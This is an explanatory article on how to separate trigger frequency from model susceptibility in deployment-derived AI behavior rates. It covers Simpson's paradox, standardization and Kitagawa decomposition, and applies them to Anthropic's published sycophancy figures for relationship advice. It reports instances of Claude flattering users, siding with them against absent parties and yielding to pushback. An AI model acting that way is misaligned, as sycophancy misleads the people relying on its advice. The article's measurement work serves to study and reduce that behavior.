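# Separating how often a trigger occurs from how susceptible an AI model is to it

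## What does a behavior rate from real conversations measure?

A deployment-derived rate is the share of real user conversations in which an AI model shows a given behavior, usually as judged by an automated classifier. AI companies such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) compute these rates to supplement the tests they write in advance. Those tests can show that a model is capable of a failure, but they give little idea of how often it happens in ordinary use, because test writers tend to pick prompts that are likely to cause it. The companies compare the rates across conversation topics and across models.

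One behavior measured this way is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, whether by excessive agreement, validation or praise, or by dropping a sound position under pressure. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported sycophancy in 9% of advice conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The higher rate could mean that Claude handles relationships worse than other topics. It could also mean that people who ask about relationships more often do things that trigger sycophancy, such as arguing with the answer, while Claude responds to an argument about a partner much as it does to one about a pension. The two percentages are consistent with either explanation.

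### How the rate is made

For its advice study, Anthropic drew 1 million claude.ai conversations at random from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out the 37,657 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic sorted these into nine domains, or topic categories, such as health, career and relationships. A conversation that touched several topics went under the most prominent one. The 9% and the 25% are shares of the conversations that remained after these steps.

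The labels come from a language model. Anthropic's tool for the purpose is Anthropic Insights, which the company first described under the name Clio. As Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains, a researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the researcher sees only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic's appendix to *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) prints several of these questions in full. One of them gives the classifier model a transcript, asks whether Claude pushes back against something the user says or refuses a request, and demands a bare yes or no. (In that question the party pushing back is Claude. Here "pushback" always means the user disputing or criticizing what the model said.)

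According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the tool tallies multiple-choice and numeric answers. It groups open-ended answers by similarity, and Claude writes a description of each group. Two runs on the same data will group the answers differently, so Anthropic recommends fixed categories for estimating how common something is. A sycophancy rate is based on this kind of tally. It is the number of conversations labeled sycophantic divided by the number of conversations in the domain.

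Nobody reads the chats during this process. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the safeguards: the model leaves private details out of its summaries, the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a further check removes any group description that still contains private information. The method costs an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. On 19,476 synthetic chats, it recovered the known topics with 94% accuracy, but the paper did not validate judgments about the model's behavior.

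Because of the privacy design, an analyst who sees a high rate in one domain cannot open the conversations to find out what the users were doing. To learn how often users pushed back, the analyst must have the classifier label pushback separately. To learn whether sycophancy is associated with pushback, the analyst must then cross-tabulate the two sets of labels. Readers cannot reconstruct that cross-tabulation from the published rate alone.

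OpenAI's procedure is broadly similar to Anthropic's but counts individual responses instead of conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, samples user turns uniformly from de-identified ChatGPT conversations and grades the single model response that follows each one, using a fixed prompt for each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. It reports rates per 100,000 turns. If a model is sycophantic once in a conversation of ten exchanges, Anthropic's method counts one sycophantic conversation out of one, while a count by turns finds one sycophantic response in ten. The two companies' figures therefore cannot be compared without conversion, even where the behavior has the same name.

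Both companies also measured only part of their traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Tamkin and colleagues excluded Anthropic's business customers. The excluded conversations may contain triggers more or less often than the ones they measured.

### What the classifier counts as sycophancy

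The advice study's classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its positions when challenged, gave praise in proportion to the merit of an idea, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. These criteria are sensible, but other researchers would choose different ones. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on which behaviors count as sycophancy. Most included favoring the user's position, even through selective framing, but they were divided on softening feedback and avoiding criticism.

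The definition of sycophancy can reverse a model's ranking. Ye and colleagues point to two sycophancy benchmarks that disagree about Google's Gemini. SycEval, which tests whether models yield to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and acceptance of the user's framing in open-ended advice, ranks it as the least. A sycophancy rate therefore measures only what its classifier counts, so comparing rates across domains is safe only when the same classifier labeled all of them.

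Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a definition that is useful here because it separates the user's part from the model's. A response is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (an expressed or implied belief, preference or self-image), the model has shifted toward that cue, and the shift has damaged what they call epistemic integrity. For example, the answer may have lost factual grounding or left out a correction it should have contained. Sympathy that leaves epistemic integrity intact is not sycophantic under this definition, and neither is changing an answer in response to new evidence.

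### Trigger, susceptibility and baseline

A trigger is a feature of the conversation that makes the behavior more likely. Many of the cues that Li and colleagues list could be triggers, including leading questions, appeals to authority and claims to expertise. Two triggers matter most in advice conversations. The more obvious one is pushback, where the user disputes the model's assessment. The other is one-sided framing, where the user gives only their own account of a matter that involves other people. In Anthropic's example, a model agrees that the user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side.

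For any one trigger and one domain, three numbers describe the situation:

- Trigger frequency, written p, is the share of the domain's conversations that contain the trigger.
- Susceptibility, written s1, is the rate of the behavior among the conversations that contain it.
- The baseline rate, written s0, is the rate of the behavior among the conversations that do not.

The word "baseline" can mislead, because baseline conversations lack only the trigger being studied. If that trigger is pushback, they may still be full of one-sided stories and leading questions, so s0 is generally above zero even under a definition like that of Li and colleagues, which requires some cue from the user before anything counts as sycophancy.

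The overall rate in the domain, with no adjustment, is the crude rate. It follows from the three numbers by counting. Take 1,000 conversations. Of these, 1,000 × p contain the trigger, and a share s1 of them show the behavior. The other 1,000 × (1 − p) lack the trigger, and a share s0 of them show it. Add the two groups of cases, divide by 1,000, and the result is

crude rate = p × s1 + (1 − p) × s0.

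This is an identity. It involves no assumption about causes, and it holds for any yes-or-no feature of a conversation, as long as the same labels go into every term. It can also take the form

crude rate = s0 + p × (s1 − s0),

which is the baseline plus the extra that goes with the trigger, scaled by how often the trigger occurs. Some useful facts drop out of this version. The crude rate always lies between s0 and s1, so no amount of pushback can lift it above the larger of the two. If s1 equals s0, trigger frequency makes no difference at all. And when a trigger is rare, the crude rate is a poor instrument for detecting changes in susceptibility: with pushback in 10% of conversations, a ten-point rise in s1 moves the crude rate by a single point.

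A high crude rate can come from any of the three terms. The figures in this table are invented.

| Invented domain | Pushback (p) | Sycophancy with pushback (s1) | Sycophancy without (s0) | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| More pushback | 60% | 20% | 5% | 14% |
| Higher susceptibility | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Higher baseline | 20% | 20% | 12.5% | 14% |

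The last three rows have the same overall sycophancy rate for different reasons. In the row with only more pushback, users argue more often, but the model behaves exactly as it did at the starting point, whether or not they argue. In the row with higher susceptibility, the model gives way in half of the conversations where users argue. In the bottom row, all of the extra sycophancy occurs in conversations where nobody argued.

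To forecast how often a new model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had it write new responses to conversations from an older model's deployment. They label each simulated rate with both the model that writes the responses and the deployment that supplied the conversations, because changing either can change the rate. Their paper, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), notes that the mix of conversations can shift with a product change, a world event or the season.

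### When the crude rates point the wrong way

The three terms can also combine so that the model does better in the domain with the higher crude rate. Here is a second invented example, with 1,000 conversations in each of two domains.

| Invented example | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with pushback | 600 | 100 |
| Sycophantic among these | 120 (20%) | 30 (30%) |
| Conversations without pushback | 400 | 900 |
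| Sycophantic among these | 20 (5%) | 72 (8%) |
| Sycophantic in total | 140 (14%) | 102 (10.2%) |

The model is sycophantic more often in B than in A, both when users push back and when they don't, even though its overall rate of sycophancy is higher in A.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population reverses inside each of its subgroups. It happens because an overall rate is a weighted average of subgroup rates, and the groups being compared weight those subgroups differently. Domain A's average gives more weight to conversations with pushback, where sycophancy is common in both domains, while B's gives more weight to conversations without it. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces the observation to Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903, though the name comes from Simpson's 1951 paper.

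This also happens in real data, such as the figures on Canadian families from the 1970s in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026). French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones, both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). But in Canada as a whole they had fewer (1.85 against 1.95). The order flipped because families in Quebec were smaller whatever their language, and 85.3% of French-speaking families lived there, compared with 6.1% of English-speaking ones. Province affects these averages in the same way that pushback affects the rates for domains A and B.

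Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. Shiffrin and colleagues call the paradox very common, but they include cases where pooling merely strengthens an effect. Neither statement establishes how often reversals occur in chat logs, whose tables are not random. With everything else in the example held fixed, A's crude rate overtakes B's once users push back in more than about 35% of A's conversations. Below that point the order is right, though the size of the gap still depends on how much users argue. In general, a full reversal happens when the effect of the difference in trigger frequency outweighs the model's better conditional rates. If the model behaves almost the same way in the two domains, a small difference in frequency is enough. The gap is distorted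 whenever the frequencies differ and the trigger affects behavior at all.

People are bad at spotting this even when they have the relevant facts. Kievit and colleagues describe experiments on a fictional university that admitted fewer women overall, though each of its two graduate schools admitted women at a higher rate than men. Participants correctly identified that one school was more selective, that women applied to it more, and that women did better in both schools. They still concluded from the totals that the university discriminated against women. In other experiments, people judged better when a visual cue pointed to the underlying cause. A chart of sycophancy by domain has no such cue because it omits trigger frequency.

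### Which number answers which question

The crude rate is the right measure of how much sycophancy users encounter, and adjusting it would make it worse for that purpose. Someone who acts on flattering advice is no better off because an argument preceded it. In the invented example, 140 of every 1,000 conversations in A are sycophantic, compared with 102 in B. A company that wants to know where its users encounter the behavior most often should multiply those rates by the traffic in each domain.

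Susceptibility describes how a model acts when provoked, and B is worse on this measure, at 30% against A's 20%. These figures should be reported with their domain, because a model's susceptibility to pushback varies by topic. The baseline rate also varies by topic, and it differs between A and B.

Explaining why two domains differ requires decomposing the gap between their crude rates into a part associated with trigger frequency and a part associated with the model's conditional rates. The 3.8-point gap between A and B is the net result of two opposing differences. Pushback is more frequent in A, which raises A's rate relative to B's, but the model's rates with and without pushback are both lower in A, which reduces it. Calculating each part requires both trigger frequencies and all four conditional rates.

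## How do epidemiologists compare groups that differ in exposure?

Epidemiologists first dealt with this problem in death rates. Old people die at higher rates than young people, so a town with many pensioners can have a higher crude death rate (deaths divided by population) than a town with few, even if people of any given age live longer in the first town. Illness rates can mislead in the same way. Two Australian health surveys in 2004–05 estimated how many people had long-term circulatory problems such as heart disease.

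| Age group | Indigenous Australians | General population |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 5% | 2% |
| 35–44 | 12% | 4% |
| 45–54 | 22% | 14% |
| 55 and over | 42% | 33% |
| All ages | 12% | 18% |

Indigenous Australians had more circulatory disease in every adult age group listed, but less of it overall. The Indigenous population is younger, so its overall figure gives more weight to ages when hardly anyone has heart disease. Differences in age distort this comparison just as differences in pushback distort the comparison of domains A and B.

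Epidemiologists usually compare such groups by standardization. They divide each group into strata, such as age bands, and either recompute the rates as if every group had the same mix of strata or compare each group's rate with the rate expected for its own mix. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, credit the actuary Neison with an early account of both methods. In December 1843 the reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London that it compare districts by the average age of the people who died in them. Neison objected that no two districts have the same distribution of ages, and his reply, read to the Society on 15 January 1844, contained both methods.

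### Direct standardization

In direct standardization, the analyst picks one mix of strata, called the standard, and applies it to every group. Each group keeps its own rate within each stratum. If the standard has shares w₁, w₂, … (adding up to 1) and a group has stratum rates r₁, r₂, …, then

standardized rate = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

With pushback as the only dividing feature there are two strata. Writing w for the standard's share of conversations with pushback gives

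standardized rate = w × s1 + (1 − w) × s0,

which is the crude-rate formula with w in place of the domain's own trigger frequency p.

Domains A and B have 1,000 conversations each, and 700 of the 2,000 contain pushback, so 35% is a reasonable standard:

- Domain A: 0.35 × 20% + 0.65 × 5% = 10.25%
- Domain B: 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 8% = 15.7%

Domain A had the higher crude rate, 14% compared with 10.2% for B, but B would have the higher rate if users pushed back in 35% of conversations in both domains and the model's conditional rates stayed the same. Those rates might not stay the same, because users who currently accept the answer might argue more mildly than those who already push back. In that case, s1 would change along with p.

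The two standardized rates are useful only for comparison with each other or with other rates that use the same standard. Neither describes what users experienced.

### The choice of standard

The results depend on the standard. The table below recomputes A and B with three standards and adds an invented domain C, where the model is sycophantic in 26.5% of conversations with pushback and 1.5% of those without.

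| Pushback in the standard | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| 35% | 10.25% | 15.7% | 10.25% |
| 60% | 14.0% | 21.2% | 16.5% |

B is worse than A under any standard because both of its conditional rates are higher, but the gap between them grows from 3.7 points when the standard contains 10% pushback to 7.2 points when it contains 60%. C looks better than A if the standard contains little pushback and worse if it contains a lot.

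At a standard pushback rate of 35%, A and C have exactly the same overall sycophancy rate, although the model behaves quite differently in the two domains. It is sycophantic more often in C after pushback (26.5% against 20%) and more often in A without pushback (5% against 1.5%). These differences cancel out when 35% of conversations include pushback.

According to *The General Linear Model and Direct Standardization* (1979), the choice of standard matters only when the group and the stratifying variable interact in their effect on the outcome. Domain and pushback interact here because pushback is associated with 15 extra points of sycophancy in domain A and 22 in domain B, rather than the same number in both. The gap between the domains therefore widens as the share of pushback in the standard increases.

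The choice of standard population also affects comparisons of real disease rates. *Rates and Rate Standardization*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), compares stomach cancer in Iceland with the Japanese prefecture of Miyagi. Recorded incidence keeps climbing with age in Iceland but declines among the oldest people in Miyagi, so Iceland looks worse relative to Miyagi when the standard population has many elderly people than when it has few. The chapter also describes thyroid cancer in Connecticut, where the age-adjusted rate for women rose smoothly between 1935 and 1975. The adjusted rate could not reveal a new peak between ages 25 and 44, which emerged in the age-specific rates after 1954. Researchers attributed the peak to radiation treatment in childhood.

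Statisticians have never settled on a correct standard. According to Keiding and Clayton, Pearson and Tocher complained in 1915 that different standards give different answers and that any particular choice would usually meet objections. They tried calculating from the data the weights that made two populations look most different, and found that some of the weights could be negative. In 1934, Yule suggested weighting all age groups equally. IARC recommends that investigators use a published standard instead of making up their own, which at least keeps studies comparable and makes it harder to choose a standard for its favorable result. For sycophancy, a company could use the mix across all its advice conversations as its standard, provided it fixes that mix in advance and reports it.

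Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, warned in 1964 that no summary statistic can replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates. That comparison is hard to read when there are twenty age bands, but a single yes-or-no trigger gives only two rates per domain, s1 and s0, so there is little reason to leave them out.

### Reweighting tests of language models

AI researchers use the same arithmetic when the mix of tasks in a test differs from the mix they care about. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives this mismatch as one reason that tests miss failures, because the queries people send after release may be more likely to cause a failure than the queries in the test.

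*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses direct standardization to compare results from before and after the researchers fixed errors in Enigmata, a collection of puzzles. The fixes slightly changed how many puzzles of each type it contained, so the researchers weighted the old accuracy on each type by the number of such puzzles in the corrected set. They call the comparison approximate because they did not rerun the old models. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) deals with a similar problem. Its researchers rewrote test questions in different writing styles, but the rewriting succeeded more often at some difficulty levels than at others, which could leave too many easy questions in the new set. They weighted the scores to match the original mix of difficulty.

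Reweighting does not always change how models rank. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) rescored 15 models on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, under three sets of weights: equal weight for each subject, weight in proportion to the number of questions, and double weight for science and mathematics. The scores changed, but the models stayed in the same order.

*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests whether language models can detect money laundering. Only about 0.12% of cases in the full test set are illicit, so the researchers ran the models on a smaller set with a much higher share of illicit cases, then weighted the results to match the full set. The weighting changed the results considerably. GPT-OSS-20B's precision, the share of the cases it flagged that were illicit, fell from 32.8% to 0.12%. The model with the best score on the small set was no longer first, and the new leader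 scored 0.2525% on a measure where flagging every case as illicit would score 0.2460%. The paper cautions that these rankings do not establish which model is better in general, but the unweighted scores would have given a badly wrong idea of how useful any of the models were.

Each of these examples uses another test set as its standard. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI come closer to real usage by sampling instead of weighting. They draw user turns uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, so each kind of conversation enters the test about as often as it occurs in that traffic. They compared this sample with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had previously caused misbehavior. For misbehaviors whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the representative sample correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared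 with 54% for the Challenging Prompts.

The forecasts were less accurate when the conversations matched current usage less closely. When the OpenAI team replaced recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Uniform sampling also seldom picks up anything rare. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. For such cases, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, which would require weighting again.

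### Indirect standardization

Direct standardization needs a rate for every stratum of every group, and sometimes those rates are missing or rest on a handful of cases. Indirect standardization works the other way round. The analyst keeps each group's own mix and borrows the stratum rates from a reference population. Multiplying the size of each stratum by the reference rate, and adding up, gives the number of cases to expect if the group behaved like the reference population. The result is a ratio:

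standardized mortality ratio (SMR) = observed cases ÷ expected cases.

In 1851, Neison published a comparison of deaths among people "of intemperate habits" with the number expected from the general population's death rates at the same ages. There were 357 deaths, about 3.25 times the expected 110. Neison concluded that no other social custom was as deadly as strong drink.

For domains A and B, suppose that the reference rates of sycophancy are 25% with pushback and 6% without.

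| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, with pushback | 600 × 25% = 150 | 100 × 25% = 25 |
| Expected, without pushback | 400 × 6% = 24 | 900 × 6% = 54 |
| Expected in total | 174 | 79 |
| Observed | 140 | 102 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.80 | 1.29 |

Domain A has about 20% fewer sycophantic conversations than its mix predicts, and B has 29% more.

The method's main practical advantage is that the analyst needs only the total number of observed cases, not how they divide between strata. When British statisticians studied the falling birth rate in 1905, English birth records did not give the mother's age, so they calculated expected births from Swedish rates for 1891. Similarly, an analyst who knew a domain's crude sycophancy rate and its pushback frequency, but not its s1 and s0, could compute a ratio by borrowing conditional rates from elsewhere. The ratio's usefulness would depend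 on whether the borrowed rates were a sensible benchmark.

Indirect standardization is also more stable when strata are small. IARC gives an invented example of a cohort with 13,001 person-years of observation, only one of them from a person over 85. The directly standardized ratio of the cohort's death rate to the general population's is 1.24 if that person dies and 0.78 if they survive, while the SMR moves only from 0.91 to 0.87. Direct standardization weights this person as heavily as all the over-85s in the standard population, whereas the SMR counts them as one person. A domain with only six pushback conversations would cause the same problem. The indirect method is therefore better when some strata are nearly empty or their rates are unknown, and the direct method is better when every stratum is well filled and the aim is to compare several groups with each other.

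That last preference arises because two SMRs are not strictly comparable. Each one weights the strata by its own group's mix, so A's 0.80 mostly reflects conversations with pushback, and B's 1.29 mostly reflects conversations without it. Dividing 1.29 by 0.80 (before rounding) suggests that B's rate is 1.605 times A's. But B's rate is 1.5 times A's with pushback and 1.6 times A's without it, so the quotient is larger than both of the ratios it is supposed to summarize.

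The error is trivial here, but it can be large. In a teaching example from OER Africa's *EPI5.5*, two populations have identical rates in each age stratum but SMRs of 7.71 and 2.2. Both have ten times the reference rate in the younger stratum and twice the reference rate in the older one. The SMRs differ only because one population is mostly young and the other mostly old. An example from IARC shows Simpson's paradox again, even though the statistic is meant to remove it. One cohort has lower ratios than another among both younger people (50% against 67%) and older people (200% against 300%), but a higher ratio overall (170% against 144%).

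The direct and indirect methods usually produce similar figures in practice, as IARC points out, so Yule's description of the indirect method as "hardly a method of standardisation at all" seems harsh. The methods diverge when the group's mix differs considerably from the standard's, the ratios to the reference rates vary between strata, and these two differences are correlated. The ratios 0.80 and 1.29 are sound comparisons of each domain with the reference rates, but using them to compare A with B requires a check against the conditional rates.

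An SMR also depends on which strata the analyst chooses. Keiding and Clayton reproduce an 1882 calculation by the Danish economist Harald Westergaard, who studied the deaths of Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. There were 341 deaths, compared with 301 expected from national death rates by age, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But most of the doctors lived in towns, where people generally died sooner. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and medicine looked like a healthy profession.

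Even the better calculation, which gives an overall ratio of 0.87, describes rural doctors poorly. In Copenhagen 108 doctors died, compared with 156 expected from local rates, but in the countryside 74 died, compared with 53 expected. Similarly, adjusting for pushback does not correct for any difference in one-sided framing between domains, and it may average over kinds of pushback that the model handles very differently.

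### Kitagawa's decomposition

Standardization compares domains at an equal mix, but it does not measure how much of the crude gap comes from the difference in mix. Kitagawa published a method for measuring this in 1955. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that her method is a special case of a regression technique that economists developed separately in the 1970s to study wage gaps.

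The derivation takes a few lines of algebra. In any stratum, let c be the share of a group's conversations that fall in it and r the rate of the behavior there. The stratum contributes c × r to the group's crude rate, so its contribution to the gap between groups A and B is cA × rA − cB × rB. That difference can take another form:

cA × rA − cB × rB = (cA − cB) × (rA + rB)/2 + (rA − rB) × (cA + cB)/2.

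Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms the equation, because the cross terms cA × rB and cB × rA cancel. The first product is the difference in shares times the average rate, and the second is the difference in rates times the average share. Summing each product over all strata splits the whole gap into a part associated with the mix and a part associated with the rates.

With a single yes-or-no trigger, the two shares are p and 1 − p, and the sums simplify to

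frequency part = (pA − pB) × (average s1 − average s0)

rate part = average p × (s1A − s1B) + (1 − average p) × (s0A − s0B).

For domains A and B, the average s1 is 25%, the average s0 is 6.5% and the average p is 35%. That gives

- frequency part: 0.50 × (25 − 6.5) = +9.25 points
- rate part: 0.35 × (20 − 30) + 0.65 × (5 − 8) = −3.5 − 1.95 = −5.45 points

and the two add up to the crude gap of 3.8 points. If the model had behaved identically in the two domains, at the average of its actual rates, the extra pushback in A would have put A's rate 9.25 points above B's. The model's lower conditional rates in A took back 5.45 of those points, of which 3.5 came from lower susceptibility and 1.95 from a lower baseline. The rate part is also exactly the difference between the directly standardized rates, 10.25% and 15.7%, because the average of the two pushback frequencies is the 35% standard used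 there.

When the parts have opposite signs, they are best reported in points. The frequency part here would be 243% of the gap, which is correct but not useful. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity center in Kazakhstan, had the same problem. Mortality there fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality within birthweight bands contributed −8.01, and a less favorable mix of birthweights contributed +0.45. The researchers had earlier attributed about 95% of the improvement to the change within bands, based on the sizes of the two parts without their signs. They withdrew the statement because they had not defined that calculation.

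Averaging the two groups is one choice of standard, and other choices change the size of each part. With B as the base, the frequency part is 11 points, the rate part is −3.7, and the remainder is −3.5. With A as the base, they are 7.5, −7.2 and +3.5. The remainder is the interaction, which arises because pushback is associated with a larger rise in sycophancy in B than in A. Kitagawa also offered a three-part version that reports the interaction separately, whereas the two-part version splits it equally between the frequency and rate parts. The choice hardly affects the conclusion for these two domains, because the difference in how often pushback occurs more than accounts for A's higher crude rate in every version.

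"Accounts for" has only an arithmetical meaning here. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which uses Kitagawa's method to compare deaths among women and men, states that the decomposition does not by itself identify any mechanism. The 9.25 points are not a forecast of what would happen if users in domain A argued less, because that depends on why they argue and what else differs between the domains. Reweighting the same table cannot answer those causal questions.

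Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the shares and rates for each group, so an organization can make a decomposition possible without disclosing records about individuals. This is useful for private chat logs. For one trigger and two domains, the organization would need to share only six percentages.

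## Does more frequent pushback explain the high rate in relationship advice?

Such a decomposition needs six percentages, and Anthropic's advice study gives only some of them. It reports how often users pushed back in relationship conversations and in the other domains, but it gives the sycophancy rates with and without pushback only for all advice conversations combined. These figures are still enough to show that more frequent pushback explains very little of the high rate in relationship advice, about half a percentage point of an 18-point gap.

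### What Anthropic published

| | Relationships | Other domains | All advice conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advice conversations | 12% | 88% | 100% |
| Sycophancy | 25% | – | 9% |
| Pushback | 21% | 15% | – |
| Sycophancy with pushback | – | – | 18% |
| Sycophancy without pushback | – | – | 9% |

A dash marks a figure that Anthropic's post does not give.

Relationships were the third-largest domain, with 12% of advice conversations, after health (27%) and career (26%). The sycophancy rate was 25% in relationship conversations and highest in spirituality, at 38%, but few people asked about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated its training on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. Out of every 100 advice conversations, about 3 were sycophantic ones about relationships, a third of the 9 in all domains combined.

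Chance can't explain a gap this large. The sample contained about 4,500 relationship conversations, so the sampling error on the 25% is only about 1.3 points either way. Classifier errors are a more serious concern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the conversations, and Anthropic checked a small subset of the labels by hand, on conversations that users had agreed to share.

In relationship conversations, Claude took the user's side against an absent person. It also sometimes helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendly behavior because they asked it to.

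When Anthropic looked for the cause of the higher rate in relationship advice, it found that users pushed back more often there than in any other domain, and that Claude was more likely to be sycophantic when they did. Anthropic thinks pushback has this effect because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and because pushback combined with a one-sided story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. It later built training scenarios from both patterns.

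ThePrint's news story *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) includes figures missing from Anthropic's post. Users pushed back in only 7.9% of conversations about parenting, which averaged under 7 turns, while conversations about relationships averaged 22. Across all domains, 38% of users added new details partway through to redirect Claude. The story also reports that 24% of users questioned or rejected Claude's advice and 15% pushed back on its analysis outright, so pushback rates, like sycophancy rates, depend on what the classifier counts.

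Neither Anthropic's post nor ThePrint gives separate sycophancy rates for conversations with and without pushback within any single domain. Claude's susceptibility and baseline rate in relationship conversations are therefore unknown, so any test of the company's explanation has to try a range of values for both.

### How much the extra pushback adds

The results below come from applying the standardization and decomposition formulas to Anthropic's rounded percentages, so the decimals are approximate. Anthropic did not publish these results.

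If relationships contribute 3 of the 9 sycophantic conversations in every 100, the other 6 come from the 88 conversations in other domains, a rate of about 6.8%. The rate for relationships is therefore about 18 points higher, or 3.7 times as high.

Pushback is 6 points more common in relationship conversations (21% against 15%), and it goes with 9 extra points of sycophancy (18% against 9%). If those 9 points apply in every domain, the difference in frequency accounts for

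0.06 × 0.09 = 0.0054,

or about half a point. That is 3% of the gap. Rounding in the published figures could make it as low as 0.4 points or as high as 0.7. ThePrint gives 15% as the pushback rate for all domains, relationships included, whereas Anthropic gives it as the average for the others. If ThePrint is right, users in the other domains pushed back about 14% of the time, and the extra pushback accounts for 0.6 points.

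Indirect standardization leads to the same conclusion. At the rates for all advice conversations, a domain with 21% pushback should have a sycophancy rate of

0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%.

The observed rate is 25%, about 2.3 times the expected rate. In the other domains, with 15% pushback, the expected rate is 10.4% and the observed rate is 6.8%, about 0.66 times the expected rate. The two expected rates differ by only half a percentage point because users argue almost as often about other subjects as about relationships.

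### The published rates do not quite add up

The expected rates are a little too high because the published figures are inconsistent. Weighting the two pushback frequencies by group size gives pushback in 15.7% of all advice conversations. At the published sycophancy rates of 18% in those conversations and 9% in the rest, the overall rate should be about 10.4%, but Anthropic reported 9%.

Rounding does not resolve this discrepancy. Suppose the true rates were 17.5% with pushback and 8.5% without it, the lowest values that round to the published figures, and the overall rate was just under 9.5%. Pushback could then occur in at most about 11% of conversations, but the published frequencies are well above that.

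The rates most likely don't match because they come from different sets of conversations. ThePrint reports that the dataset included 100,000 conversations users had submitted as feedback, as well as the random sample. Anthropic may also have left out conversations that ended after a single answer when it compared rates with and without pushback, since users can't push back without replying. Either would produce a mismatch, but both are guesses.

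The mismatch hardly affects the main result. Scaling both conditional rates down by the same factor to match an overall rate of 9% gives 15.6% with pushback and 7.8% without. The extra pushback in relationships then accounts for 0.47 percentage points of the gap instead of 0.54.

### What if pushback matters more in relationships?

The half-point estimate assumes that pushback raises sycophancy by 9 points in relationship conversations, as it does on average, but the effect there might be much larger. Someone who disputes advice about a divorce is likely to be more upset than someone who disputes advice about a pension. Anthropic's remark about pushback combined with one side of a story also suggests a larger effect.

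The 25% overall rate limits how much the extra pushback can explain, because the more sycophancy occurs after pushback, the less can occur without it. The table below shows four possibilities that match the published 25% and 21%, and what would happen in each if users pushed back only as often as they do elsewhere.

| Assumption about relationship conversations | With pushback (s1) | Without pushback (s0) | Rate if pushback fell to 15% |
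|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback adds 9 points | 32% | 23% | 24.5% |
| Pushback doubles the rate | 41% | 21% | 23.8% |
| Baseline is the same as for all advice (9%) | 85% | 9% | 20.4% |
| Every conversation with pushback is sycophantic | 100% | 5% | 19.3% |

The bottom row shows the largest effect pushback could have, by assuming that Claude gives way every time a user argues about a relationship. Even then, reducing pushback to the level of other domains would lower the rate by less than 6 points, to 19.3%, which is still far above the 6.8% average elsewhere.

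That case is also very hard to believe. Relationship conversations with pushback make up about 2.5% of advice conversations. If Claude were sycophantic in all of them, they would account for nearly all the sycophancy after pushback in the study, and Claude would have been sycophantic in only about 2% of the conversations with pushback on other topics. Pushback would then have to make Claude considerably less sycophantic about health, work and money. The first two rows are much more plausible, and in those the extra pushback explains 0.5 to 1.2 points.

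The third row shows that either Claude's baseline sycophancy rate in relationship conversations is above the 9% for advice in general, or Claude gives way in at least 85% of the relationship conversations where users push back. Either way, Claude must respond differently in relationship conversations, whether the difference arises with pushback or without it. The first possibility seems much more likely. If pushback doubles the rate, for example, Claude is sycophantic in about a fifth of relationship conversations without pushback.

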